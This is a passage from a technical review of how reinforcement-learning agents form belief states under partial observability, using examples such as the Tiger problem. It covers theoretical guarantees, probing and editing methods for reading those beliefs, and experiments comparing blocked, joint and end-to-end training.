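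This result does not settle whether a trained module's belief is accurate and readable, for two reasons. The first is that the result concerns what information is kept, not its format. The core test probabilities are a linear function of the belief, but a network's summary z can encode them in any way its predictor can decode, so a simple probe might fail to read them.

The other reason is that a trained module's predictions are only approximately right. In Tiger, a forecast error of 0.01 corresponds to a belief error of about 0.014. If listening were only 51% accurate, the forecast would be 0.49 + 0.02p, and the same forecast error would correspond to a belief error of 0.50. Where observations carry little information about the hidden state, a module can predict their probabilities almost perfectly and still have a poor belief.

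### When next-step prediction falls short

The result assumes correct predictions for whole sequences, but many agents train only on the next observation. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) shows that single observations are enough if no state's observation probabilities are a weighted combination of those of other states. The condition holds in the Tiger problem, but it cannot hold when there are more states than possible observations. The belief then depends on tests several steps long.

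Suppose an agent sees a red or blue card, walks ten steps down a featureless corridor and then sees the card again. Until the last step, the next-step forecast is the same for both colours, so a perfect forecast in the middle of the corridor is no evidence that the memory contains the colour.

A recurrent module still has to carry the colour, because it needs it for the forecast at the end. If z′ is the summary that the module computes from z, a₁ and o₁, then

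p(o₁, o₂ | z, a₁, a₂) = p(o₁ | z, a₁) × p(o₂ | z′, a₂)

and the same step extends to sequences of any length. Exact next-step prediction after every possible history, together with a summary that updates itself from its previous value, therefore gives exact prediction of the whole future.

In practice, either condition can fail. If training cuts experience into sequences shorter than the corridor, the error at the end produces no gradient at the step where the card appeared. A transformer can also attend to the card directly when the forecast depends on it, so its summaries in the corridor may omit the colour.

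Forecasting each future time separately can also lose information. Suppose a machine is about to show two symbols, each 0 or 1. In one hidden state the symbols always match, and in another they always differ. Each symbol is 0 half the time in both states, so separate forecasts of the two symbols are the same in both states. Only a joint forecast depends on the state. The contrastive loss of Guo and colleagues scores one future time at a time, so it has this weakness at any single step. Training at every step largely fixes this, because once the first symbol has appeared, the forecast of the second depends on the hidden state.

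### States that differ only in reward

Observations cannot distinguish states with identical observable futures, but the rewards in those states may differ. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows how much this can matter, using a standard problem called load/unload. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the other. It observes whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load.

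The problem has ten states, since the agent can be loaded or unloaded in each cell, but only five core tests. Carrying a load changes nothing the agent will observe, so a PSR merges the loaded and unloaded versions of each cell. Baisero and Amato computed the closest approximation to the true rewards that is linear in the PSR. It gave 0.5 for any visit to an end of the corridor, where the true reward is 1 for a useful visit and 0 for a useless one. The best policy under these approximate rewards is to go to one end and stay there. In the real task, that policy earned a return of 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the correct policy and 1.2 for random moves.

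Of the 63 small problems they examined, most from a well-known repository, eight had rewards that a PSR could not represent exactly. They could solve six of the eight, and in five of those the PSR policy did worse than the correct one. These experiments used exact planners rather than neural networks, but the problem carries over to blocked training. A module trained only to predict observations has no training signal to remember the load, just as it has none to remember the goal in VariBAD's grid.

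They solve this by adding expected rewards to the predictions, which gave policies as good as the correct ones in all six problems. A simpler option is to treat the reward as another observation. Baisero and Amato object that the agent could then use its rewards to infer the hidden state, although rewards are often unavailable after training. Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*, use PSR theory to justify blocked training, and avoid the problem by assuming that the observation determines the reward. In one of their benchmarks, they make this true by adding the reward to the observation. Theory therefore supports modules that also predict reward, like most of those in the previous section, more firmly than it supports modules that predict only observations.

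### What exact values determine

Learning values can also force a memory to hold a belief. In the Tiger problem, the expected reward for opening the left door is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

The problem then restarts, so later rewards add the same constant whatever p was. An exact estimate of this value determines p, just as a forecast of the next sound does. For example, the value is −83.5 only if p is 0.85. So it is unsurprising that some networks trained only on values encode beliefs.

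This argument holds only if the agent estimates a separate value for each action. Many agents estimate only the value of the situation as a whole, and in the Tiger problem that value is the same whether the 0.85 probability is on the left or the right. Estimating it would therefore not require the memory to record which side is more likely, although the policy would still need that information.

Values also leave out anything that doesn't affect reward. Suppose an agent sees a lamp, either red or blue, once before a curtain hides it, and the colour never affects any reward. Every exact value is then the same for both colours, so a value learner doesn't need to remember which one it saw, though it might do so by accident. A module trained to predict observations does have to remember the colour if the curtain sometimes opens again, but not if it stays closed for good.

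The table shows which facts a memory must keep in order to be exactly right under each kind of training.

| Hidden fact | Predicting observations | Predicting observations and rewards | Learning the value of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side the tiger is on | Must keep | Must keep | Must keep |
| Colour of a lamp that the agent will see again | Must keep | Must keep | May drop |
| Load that affects only reward | May drop | Must keep | Must keep |

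### How much return an imperfect summary can lose

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, connect errors in a summary to lost return. They begin with two conditions under which a summary z is good enough for optimal decisions:

- **P1:** z and the action give the same expected reward as the whole history and the action.
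- **P2:** z and the action give the same probabilities for the next summary as the whole history and the action.

P2 always holds if z meets two stricter conditions:

- **P2a:** the agent can compute the next summary from z, the action and the new observation.
- **P2b:** z and the action give the correct probabilities for the next observation.

The belief state meets all of these. A memory that ignores the lamp can meet P1 and P2 but fails P2b when the curtain might open. It loses no return, although it leaves out information about the room.

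Now suppose that the conditions hold only approximately. The predicted reward is always within ε of the correct one, and the predicted distribution of the next summary is always within a distance δ of the correct one. If the agent plans as though z were the true state, its expected return over T steps is at most 2α below the best possible, where

α = Tε + δ × [ρ(V₂) + ρ(V₃) + … + ρ(V_T)]

Here Vₜ is the estimated value at step t, and ρ measures how much that value varies between summaries. If the distance δ is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values.

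In a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest and lowest values is at most 9 at the second step, 8 at the third and so on, and these bounds add up to 45. If ε and δ are both 0.01, then α is at most 0.10 + 0.01 × 22.5 = 0.325, and the agent loses at most 0.65 out of a possible return of 10.

The bound requires small errors after every possible history, including those the agent almost never meets, whereas training reduces the average error on the histories the agent does meet. The bound has no term for the source of the gradients, so blocking reward and value gradients would improve it only by making ε and δ smaller, and if the module never predicts reward, nothing directly keeps ε small.

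Subramanian and colleagues derive a similar bound for errors in the belief itself. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and that the probabilities in the belief are off by at most 0.01 in total. The bound on the loss is then 5.6, while returns can range only from −10 to 10. This bound is loose, and a nearly correct belief will usually lose far less.

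### Self-predictive summaries

Ni and colleagues arrange these conditions in a hierarchy. At the top are observation-predictive summaries, which meet P1, P2a and P2b and which they identify with belief states. Next come self-predictive summaries, which meet P1 and P2. At the bottom are summaries that preserve only the best achievable value of each action. A summary that qualifies for one level also qualifies for the levels below it, but not necessarily for those above. A self-predictive loss, though a form of prediction, may therefore let the module discard information about the lamp. This is a reason to prefer a loss based on predicting observations when the goal is to inspect an agent's beliefs about everything it can observe.

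Ni and colleagues also prove a result that favours joint training. If a summary is self-predictive in the sense of P2 and gives the exact value Q of every action, it also determines the expected reward:

r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

where γ is the discount on later rewards. In other words, the reward is the value now minus the discounted value one step later. Joint training can therefore do without a separate reward predictor. Blocked training cannot use this route, because the gradients of the value loss never reach the module.

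The theory guarantees very little for a blocked module trained only on a self-predictive loss. The theorem from the previous section rules out collapse to a constant summary in the linear case, but it does not determine which features the summary encodes, so a full-rank summary could still omit information about the tiger.

Their analysis also explains why a stop-gradient on the prediction target matters in random environments. The average squared error of a forecast g splits into two parts:

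E‖g − z′‖² = ‖g − E[z′]‖² + variance of z′

Better forecasts reduce only the first part. If gradients flow into the target, training can also reduce the second part by making z′ the same whatever the agent observes, which erases the information the observation added. Ni and colleagues prove that, with a stop-gradient on the target, summaries that correctly predict the average next summary can be a stationary point of training.

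The average contains less information than the full distribution, which P2 requires. In the Tiger problem, for instance, the average belief after one more sound equals the present belief whether listening is 85% or 65% accurate, so a correct forecast of the average would not show how informative the next sound will be.

### A guarantee for a blocked agent

Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, prove guarantees for an agent whose belief module receives no policy gradients. The agent has three parts, which take turns learning:

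1. A latent model learns a simplified version of the environment from recorded states, observations, actions and rewards.
2. A belief encoder learns to imitate Bayes' rule within that model. It takes the old belief, the action and the new observation, and outputs a new belief.
3. A policy reads the parameters of the belief and learns from reward.

The first guarantee is that the average gap between the policy's values in the real environment and in the latent model is at most L/(1 − γ), where L is a weighted sum of the errors in rewards, transitions, observations and belief updates. The second guarantee is that histories with similar beliefs have similar optimal values, up to an error that shrinks with L but grows for histories that the policy rarely produces. A policy should therefore lose little value by treating similar beliefs alike.

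The proofs assume that the agent can see the true state during training, as it could in a simulator. They also assume that the environment keeps returning to its starting point and that the agent can observe each return. The theorems measure belief error by the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. Training instead minimises a KL divergence, which controls that distance only in the limit where the model's states become discrete.

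Like the previous bounds, these are loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, an average belief error of 0.001 alone permits a gap of 10, when the largest possible return is 100. The theorems also depend only on the size of the errors, so they would apply equally to a jointly trained encoder with errors of the same size.

Avalos and colleagues compared five runs of their blocked agent with five runs each of an end-to-end recurrent agent and of DVRL, the jointly trained agent of Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues. In a card game that requires naming the suit seen eight steps earlier, only the blocked agent learned to remember that far back. The end-to-end agent learned faster at balancing a pole without seeing velocities, but the blocked agent eventually caught up. The blocked agent earned the most in a version of Space Invaders that hides which way the aliens are moving. However, it was also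 the only agent whose training used the true states, so these results do not isolate the effect of the block.

### What a linear memory can hold

The guarantees so far assume that the module's architecture can represent the required summary. Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent memory whose weights can depend on the action can do so if every action moves each state to exactly one state, and no two states to the same one. The transition step of Bayes' rule then only reorders the entries of the log-belief. Reordering is a linear operation, so a memory with one number per state can reproduce the log-belief exactly.

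They also cover environments that follow such rules except with a small probability η. They construct a linear filter whose long-run rate of wrong guesses about the current state is at most roughly proportional to η log(1/η), the same rate as for the exact Bayesian filter. This result assumes that every observation is possible in every state and that no two states have identical observation probabilities.

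The filter identifies the most likely state, but its output is not a calibrated belief. At each step it keeps a fraction 1 − c of the old log-belief and adds a fraction c of the new evidence. In the Tiger problem, a run of sounds from the left would move its log-odds towards 1.73 but never past it, so the implied probability would stay below 0.85. The correct belief is already about 0.97 after two such sounds. A policy head could still learn to act on the filter's output, but a person who read it as a probability would be misled.

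Zhao and colleagues tested several memories in a small game with 12 positions on a ring. A policy given the raw log-beliefs from exact Bayesian filtering learned slowly, and its results varied widely between runs, because the log-beliefs drifted further and further below zero. The policy earned the highest return of all the agents when the same log-beliefs were converted into probabilities. A memory can therefore contain the full belief and still be hard for a policy head to use. Their theorems show only that a suitable linear memory exists, not that training a network on prediction or reward would produce one.

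### One bit of memory

All these results become harder to apply when the memory is too small to hold everything prediction requires. Suppose an agent sees two cues, A and B, at the start of each episode. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The next ten observations all repeat A. The agent then chooses between two doors, and B determines which door gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. The memory holds a single bit, and the predictor and the policy see nothing else.

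If the memory keeps A, the predictor gets all ten observations right. Without A, it would have to guess, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of log-probability loss with natural logarithms), for each observation. Keeping A therefore reduces the total loss by about 6.9 nats. Keeping B doesn't reduce the loss if the module predicts only observations, and reduces it by at most 0.69 nats if the module also predicts the reward. Blocked training keeps A in both cases. The policy then has to guess which door gives the reward, so the average return falls from 1 to 0.5, and training the policy for longer would not help.

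End-to-end training favours B, because A has no effect on reward. Joint training can keep either one, depending on how heavily the task is weighted. Keeping B raises the return by 0.5, so if the module predicts only observations, each unit of return has to count for more than about 14 nats for joint training to keep B. A blocked module could also keep B if its reward loss were weighted more than ten times as heavily as its observation loss. With squared error for reward, guessing would add only 0.25 to the loss, and the weight would have to be about 28.

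With two bits of memory, the conflict would disappear. Real belief modules have far more than two bits, but image streams also contain far more than two cues, and a loss summed over pixels gives a large, irrelevant pattern more weight than a small, important object. In an actual agent, Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder reproduced brick patterns but missed road tiles. Benchmarks with deliberate distractions measure this effect more systematically.

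The one-bit agent also shows that accuracy depends on the question asked. Its belief about A is perfect, but its memory contains nothing about B, so testing only one cue would give a misleading picture of the agent's beliefs as a whole.

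## How a belief state is tested for fidelity and readability

Decoding a belief from a memory shows only that the memory contains the information. A "clean" belief state has several properties, and a memory can have some without others, as these examples from the Tiger problem show.

| Property | A memory that lacks it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An observer can recover the correct belief | Keeps only the latest sound | Train a probe |
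| The stated uncertainty is calibrated | States 0.99 when the correct belief is 0.85 | Compare stated and exact probabilities |
| Nothing irrelevant is in it | Keeps the order of the sounds as well as the count | Predict the memory from the belief |
| A simple probe can read it | Holds the belief in a scrambled form | Compare linear and nonlinear probes |
| The policy acts on what the probe reads | Holds a belief that the policy ignores | Edit the memory and watch the action |

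These tests work best where researchers can compute the exact belief. If they know only the true hidden state, they can train a probe to predict that state instead, but the probe will make mistakes even when the memory is perfect. In the Tiger problem, for example, no probe can locate the tiger more than 85% of the time after one sound.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe is a small separate model that estimates a known quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Training the probe does not change the network. A linear probe computes its estimate b̂ from weighted sums of the activations z plus constants c, so b̂ = Wz + c, where W holds the weights. A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer.

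In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. They computed the exact belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear probe to estimate it from the network's 64 activations. The exact beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the probe's estimates reproduced it closely.

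The next test used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third bit that depends on both. In this process, different beliefs often give the same forecast for the next bit. A probe on the last layer failed to recover the beliefs, but a probe on all the layers together succeeded. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept more information than it needed to predict the next bit.

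*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) justifies linear probes by noting that correct forecasts are weighted sums of the belief. A network that forecasts through a linear readout therefore benefits from storing the belief in linear form. This benefit is smaller if the predictor has hidden layers of its own, so the belief may be harder to read from the memory.

A linear probe can also fail because researchers train it to predict the wrong form of the belief. Zhao and colleagues constructed a linear memory that holds log-beliefs. In the Tiger problem, such a memory might hold the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds. A linear probe can compute the log-odds exactly by multiplying this count by 1.73. It cannot compute the probability that the tiger is on the left exactly, because that probability is 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97 for counts of 0, 1 and 2, while a straight line through the first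 two values gives 1.20 for the third.

### Baselines and control tasks

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If the hidden state is the same 90% of the time, a probe that always names that state is 90% accurate without reading anything. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, therefore reports the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) ÷ (1 − majority)

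where "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the commonest state. With a majority of 0.90, an accuracy of 0.92 is a recovery of only 0.20. Allchin also trains the same kind of network directly on the true state, to check that it could hold the state at all. Another check uses data from random play, because an agent that keeps itself in a few familiar situations makes the probe's job easier.

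A probe may also work out the answer itself from raw information that the network has passed along. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. To check for this problem, they trained the same kind of probe on the agent's observations. Probes on the agent's memory did far better, so the agent must have computed much of the answer itself.

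A control task measures how much a probe can do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Since the labels have no pattern, a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

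| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise so much that its accuracy is weak evidence about the language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels can produce a fairly trivial memorisation task that does not resemble language. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning than as a measure of what a network knows.

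Shai and colleagues shuffled the exact beliefs among the input sequences and fitted the probe again. The refitted probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle, which shows that a linear probe could not produce the fractal from arbitrary labels. The fit to the real beliefs improved as the transformer trained, and a probe fitted to only 20% of the data still worked on new inputs.

A probe could also use time as a shortcut. A Tiger agent usually becomes more certain as it listens, so a probe could estimate its certainty from the step number alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels only among activations from the same position in a sequence. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position, so any advantage the real probe has over it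 must come from something else.

### Why a probe cannot test calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Calibration does not guarantee a good belief. In the Tiger problem, an agent that always gives each door a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, because the tiger is behind each door half the time, but it ignores every sound. Comparing an agent's probabilities with the exact belief exposes both overconfidence and ignored evidence.

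The probabilities have to come from the agent itself, because a probe learns its own scale. Suppose an agent's memory holds log-odds twice as large as they should be, so that one sound from the left counts as 3.47 instead of 1.73. Converting these log-odds directly to a probability gives 0.97 instead of 0.85. A probe trained on the correct log-odds would learn to halve the number and report 0.85, which would hide the agent's overconfidence.

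The predictor outputs its forecasts as explicit probabilities. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares such forecasts with exact ones by summing the KL divergence between them over each 20-step episode. If the exact probability of hearing the tiger on the left is 0.745 and the network gives 0.70, that step adds about 0.005. This tests the memory and the predictor together, so either could cause a large divergence.

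### State-machine simulation

A probe can show that a belief is in the memory, but not what else is there. Mikulik and colleagues adapted a stricter test from theoretical computer science. A state machine has internal states, a rule for updating them and a rule for producing outputs. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B has a counterpart in A, with corresponding updates and outputs. A recurrent agent and an exact Bayesian agent are both state machines, and they are equivalent if each simulates the other.

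Real networks match only approximately, so the test measures the errors. Kuo and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Run both agents on the same histories, and record the network's state z and the exact belief b at every step.
2. Train one MLP to map z to b and another to map b to z.
3. Apply both maps to new episodes. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the mapped states and the real ones.
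4. Give each agent the states mapped from the other and let it choose actions from them. The output dissimilarity is the resulting difference in return.

This gives four numbers: a state dissimilarity and an output dissimilarity in each direction. The agents are equivalent if all four are low. The output comparison uses return because different policies may be equally good. For prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues use the KL divergence between forecasts instead.

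Suppose a Tiger agent has listened twice and its memory stores both sounds in order, with 1 for left and −1 for right.

| Sounds heard | Network state z | Exact belief b |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | (1, 1) | 0.97 |
| Left, right | (1, −1) | 0.50 |
| Right, left | (−1, 1) | 0.50 |
| Right, right | (−1, −1) | 0.03 |

Every memory z has one correct belief b, so z can be mapped to b exactly and the state dissimilarity is zero. A belief of 0.50 cannot be mapped back exactly, because it corresponds to two memories. The best map outputs their average, (0, 0), with a mean squared error of 1. The two sounds differ 25.5% of the time, so the state dissimilarity in this direction is 0.255. After four sounds there are 16 possible memories but only five beliefs, and the dissimilarity rises to 0.38. A memory that stored only the count would have zero dissimilarity in both directions.

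The output dissimilarity can still be zero. If the policy head adds the two numbers, (0, 0) leads to the same action as (1, −1), so the agent acts exactly like the Bayesian one even though its memory contains more than the belief.

Passing only the belief-to-network test is no better. A memory that always outputs the same vector can be predicted perfectly from the belief, so its state dissimilarity in that direction is zero. But it contains no information about the tiger.

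The network-to-belief state test is so weak that some untrained networks pass it. Mikulik and colleagues found low state dissimilarity in untrained recurrent networks on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses between options with unknown payouts. Kuo and colleagues found the same in their untrained recurrent layers. These networks probably pass because random weights tend to map each history to a different state, much as the memory in the table does, and a powerful enough MLP can then compute the belief from that state. Evidence that training produced a belief should therefore include a comparison with the same network before training.

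The result of the test in the other direction depends on which belief the researchers compute. If they compute only a belief about the tiger, a memory that also tracks the rain will look cluttered, even if the rain is predictable and an inspector would want to know about it. A module trained to predict every observation could do worse on this test than one trained on reward because it keeps more of the full belief state.

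Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states before computing the mean squared error, which grows with the size of the activations. They also kept only as many directions as the exact belief has dimensions, choosing those in which the activations varied most. These directions covered 88% to 97% of the variance in trained networks, and the state dissimilarity doesn't measure anything stored in the others.

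### Editing the belief

Blocking task gradients stops the policy from shaping the belief, but doesn't make the policy use it. The policy head may rely on some other feature of the memory that happens to accompany the belief. To find out, researchers change the belief and see whether the action changes to match. With a linear probe that has weights w, the smallest edit that moves its reading by δ is

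Δz = δw ÷ ‖w‖²

In the Tiger problem, editing the belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.50 to 0.97 should make a good agent stop listening and open the right-hand door. If the edit raises it only to 0.85, the agent should keep listening. A fair test therefore includes edits that should change the action and edits that should not.

A large enough edit in any direction might disrupt the agent, so researchers compare each targeted edit with a random one of the same size. Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's plans to make it take the longer of two routes. Edits to the last layer based on the trained probes succeeded 98.8% of the time. Random edits of similar size succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points between probes. Allchin applies the same test to hidden states, checking whether the agent's action changes to the one the edited state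 implies.

An accurate probe can still find directions that the network does not use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) edited the beliefs that a linear probe had decoded almost perfectly from Shai and colleagues' transformer, but this barely changed the network's forecasts. They then fitted ridge probes, which add a penalty λ on large weights. The error after editing is the squared gap between the network's forecasts and the ones the edited belief implies.

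| Probe | Decoding error | Error after editing |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The ridge probe decodes about 40 times worse, but its edits come about 100 times closer to the right forecasts. Emneby and colleagues explain this with a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the belief ÷ (variance + λ/n)

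where n is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction that barely varies can get a huge weight. For example, a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. To raise this probe's reading by 0.5, the edit moves the first direction by only 0.0025. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.099, and the same change in the reading moves the first direction by 0.97. If the network uses that direction, only the second probe's edit will have much effect.

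Tests on new data did not reveal the problem with the unpenalised probe, which still decoded about ten times better than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes edits work best. This method favours the ridge probe in the comparison above, but they selected that probe from only about a dozen candidates, all trained purely to decode, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. The belief module with the lowest probe error therefore may not be the one whose decoded belief best explains what the agent does.

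A successful edit does not prove that the policy normally uses the direction, because the edit can push activations to values that never occur naturally and trigger behaviour the agent would not otherwise show. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by making only edits that corresponded to valid beliefs and, in a second experiment on a language model, by copying activation values from real inputs. A failed edit is also inconclusive, because the memory may hold the belief in two places and the policy may read the unedited copy.

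## Experiments in small tasks with a known correct belief

In a small task, researchers can compute the correct belief after every observation and compare an agent's memory with it. Several such experiments found that training on reward alone can lead an agent's memory to capture much of the correct belief. Researchers therefore need to compare an agent whose belief module is blocked from reward and value gradients with one that learned well from reward.

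### Beliefs that agents learn from reward alone

*Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) trains recurrent networks by Q-learning, which estimates the value of every available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a 50-step corridor. Its first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down from the junction at the far end. After that, every cell looks the same until the junction, where the correct turn earns a reward of 4.

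They estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the correct belief, which is how many bits of information one provides about the other. The maze has 51 positions and two possible treasure locations, making 102 states, so a memory that always identified the state would hold about 6.7 bits (log₂ 102). The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

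An agent could act perfectly in this maze with one bit of memory, because it can see the junction when it arrives. The other bits record how far along the corridor it is, which the network needs to estimate Q-values accurately. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the treasure by 0.98, so the value of moving right is 4 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 1.46, at the start of the corridor and 3.92 one step before the junction. An exact value therefore determines the position, just as it determines the tiger's side in the Tiger problem. A network that learned only a policy would not need to track its position for this purpose. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results from policy-gradient agents, but they did not test any.

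Networks with more information about the belief also tended to get higher returns. The correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82 in the T-Maze and 0.55 in a version where 30% of moves went in a random direction. It was about 0.6 in two versions of a mountain-climbing task where the agent observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. But both quantities rise during training, so some correlation would appear even if neither depended on the other.

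Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the network noisy observations of them. The network kept losing information about these variables, and gaining information about the relevant ones, long after the policy was optimal. It never discarded the irrelevant information completely. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, it still held more bits about them than about its position and the treasure, because there was more to know about them. These figures measure information in any form, so they do not show whether a simple probe could read it.

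*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used linear probes. It started from experiments in which mice learned that a drink would follow an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version the drink always came, and in another it failed to come on 10% of trials. The mice's dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles the error in a forecast of reward, responded less to later drinks when the drink was certain and more when it was uncertain.

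A belief state explains the difference. If the drink is certain to come, it becomes more expected as time passes, but if it might not come, waiting is evidence that it won't. For example, if the initial probability of a drink is 0.90, and 90% of the drinks that come would have arrived by now, the probability that one is still on its way has fallen to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.10), or about 0.47, and its arrival would be a surprise.

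Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 50 units to estimate future reward in simulations of these tasks. The networks chose no actions and were not trained to predict observations. Their errors reproduced the dopamine pattern in both versions. A linear probe on the networks explained 61% of the variance in the correct beliefs when the drink was certain, up from 38% before training, and 67% when it was not, up from 41%.

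Value learning thus made the belief easier to read but left about a third of it unexplained. It also did not need the belief, since networks with only two units estimated the values accurately. The belief in this simulation has 25 components, and a probe recovered much less of it from these small networks. Even a random recurrent network could support good value estimates and readable beliefs if its starting weights had a suitable scale and a linear output layer was trained on top. Trained and untrained networks differed most clearly in their timing. The correct belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a drink, and so did the activity of every trained network, but not that of the untrained ones.

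Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps. The networks behaved almost identically to exact Bayesian agents. In a state-machine comparison, the Bayesian agent could replace the network with little error, but the network could not always replace the Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks kept more information than they needed, such as the order of a series of coin tosses.

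The networks that predicted coin tosses stored irrelevant information even though they were trained on prediction alone, so training on reward is not the only cause of this problem. An ordinary predictive loss does not penalise a network for remembering the order of the tosses. Keeping irrelevant information out of the belief state may require a separate penalty on how much information the module stores.

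### Giving the memory the form of a belief

Another approach is to build the belief's form into the agent but still train the agent on reward. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* did this in a pilot experiment with a guessing game. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The amount of noise varies between episodes, and the agent does not know it. The agent receives a reward of −0.05 each time it waits for another observation, 1 for a correct guess, and −1 for a wrong one.

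The policy that read a running mean of the evidence and a measure of its uncertainty earned 0.919 on average, and the policy with an ordinary summary earned 0.924. On episodes noisier than any in training, they earned 0.650 and 0.643, respectively. Both differences are smaller than the spread between runs, with three runs per policy.

A third version had an extra loss that trained the two statistics to match the correct belief, which the simulator can compute. On the noisier episodes, its return was 0.634 and its calibration error was 0.170, compared with 0.650 and 0.160 without the extra loss. This version made decisions sooner but seemed to overfit the training conditions. These differences are also small, and the game is very simple, but they are not evidence that a belief-like form or a correct training target is enough to improve an agent.

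### Six kinds of task with matched agents

Kuo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on blocked training. They compared their blocked agent with an end-to-end agent on six kinds of task, which differ in the hidden fact and the evidence for it.

| Task | Hidden fact | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | How often each arm pays out | Rewards |
| Dynamic bandit | Which of two payout rates each arm has now | Rewards |
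| Tiger | The tiger's side | Sounds, and the reward for opening a door |
| Dynamic Tiger | The tiger's side, which changes on 10% of steps | Sounds, and the reward for opening a door |
| Oracle bandit | Which of ten arms pays best | Rewards |
| Latent goal cart | Which end of a track is the goal | A noisy reward based on distance |

The ten task variants included three versions of the dynamic bandit and two versions of each Tiger task, one with 80% accurate listening and one with 70%. Both agents had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units that fed the policy. In the blocked agent, the bottleneck output the mean and variance of the belief distribution. Kuo and colleagues trained each agent at least five times on each variant. The blocked agent took 30% to 40% longer to train because of its predictor networks.

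Both agents approached the best possible return in eight of the ten variants. Only the blocked agent did so in the dynamic Tiger problem with 70% accurate listening and in the oracle bandit.

In the oracle bandit, the agent makes six choices. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the best. Choosing the eleventh arm first and then the best arm five times gives an average total reward of 25.55 before discounting. Trying the ten arms one by one until finding the best, then staying with it, gives 14.4. The end-to-end agent learned to choose the eleventh arm first but did not use the information consistently.

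### Tidier memories, but not always more accurate ones

Kuo and colleagues ran the state-machine comparison on the bottleneck, using histories from the Bayes-optimal agent. It has two state dissimilarities: clutter, the error in predicting the bottleneck from the belief, and recovery error, the error in predicting the belief from the bottleneck. The next table gives the clutter, in hundredths, for nine of the variants, including the joint agent.

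| Task | End-to-end | Joint | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.38 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | 2.38 | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic bandit, unequal payouts | 3.49 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 8.04 | 9.07 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 4.51 | 3.46 | 2.97 |
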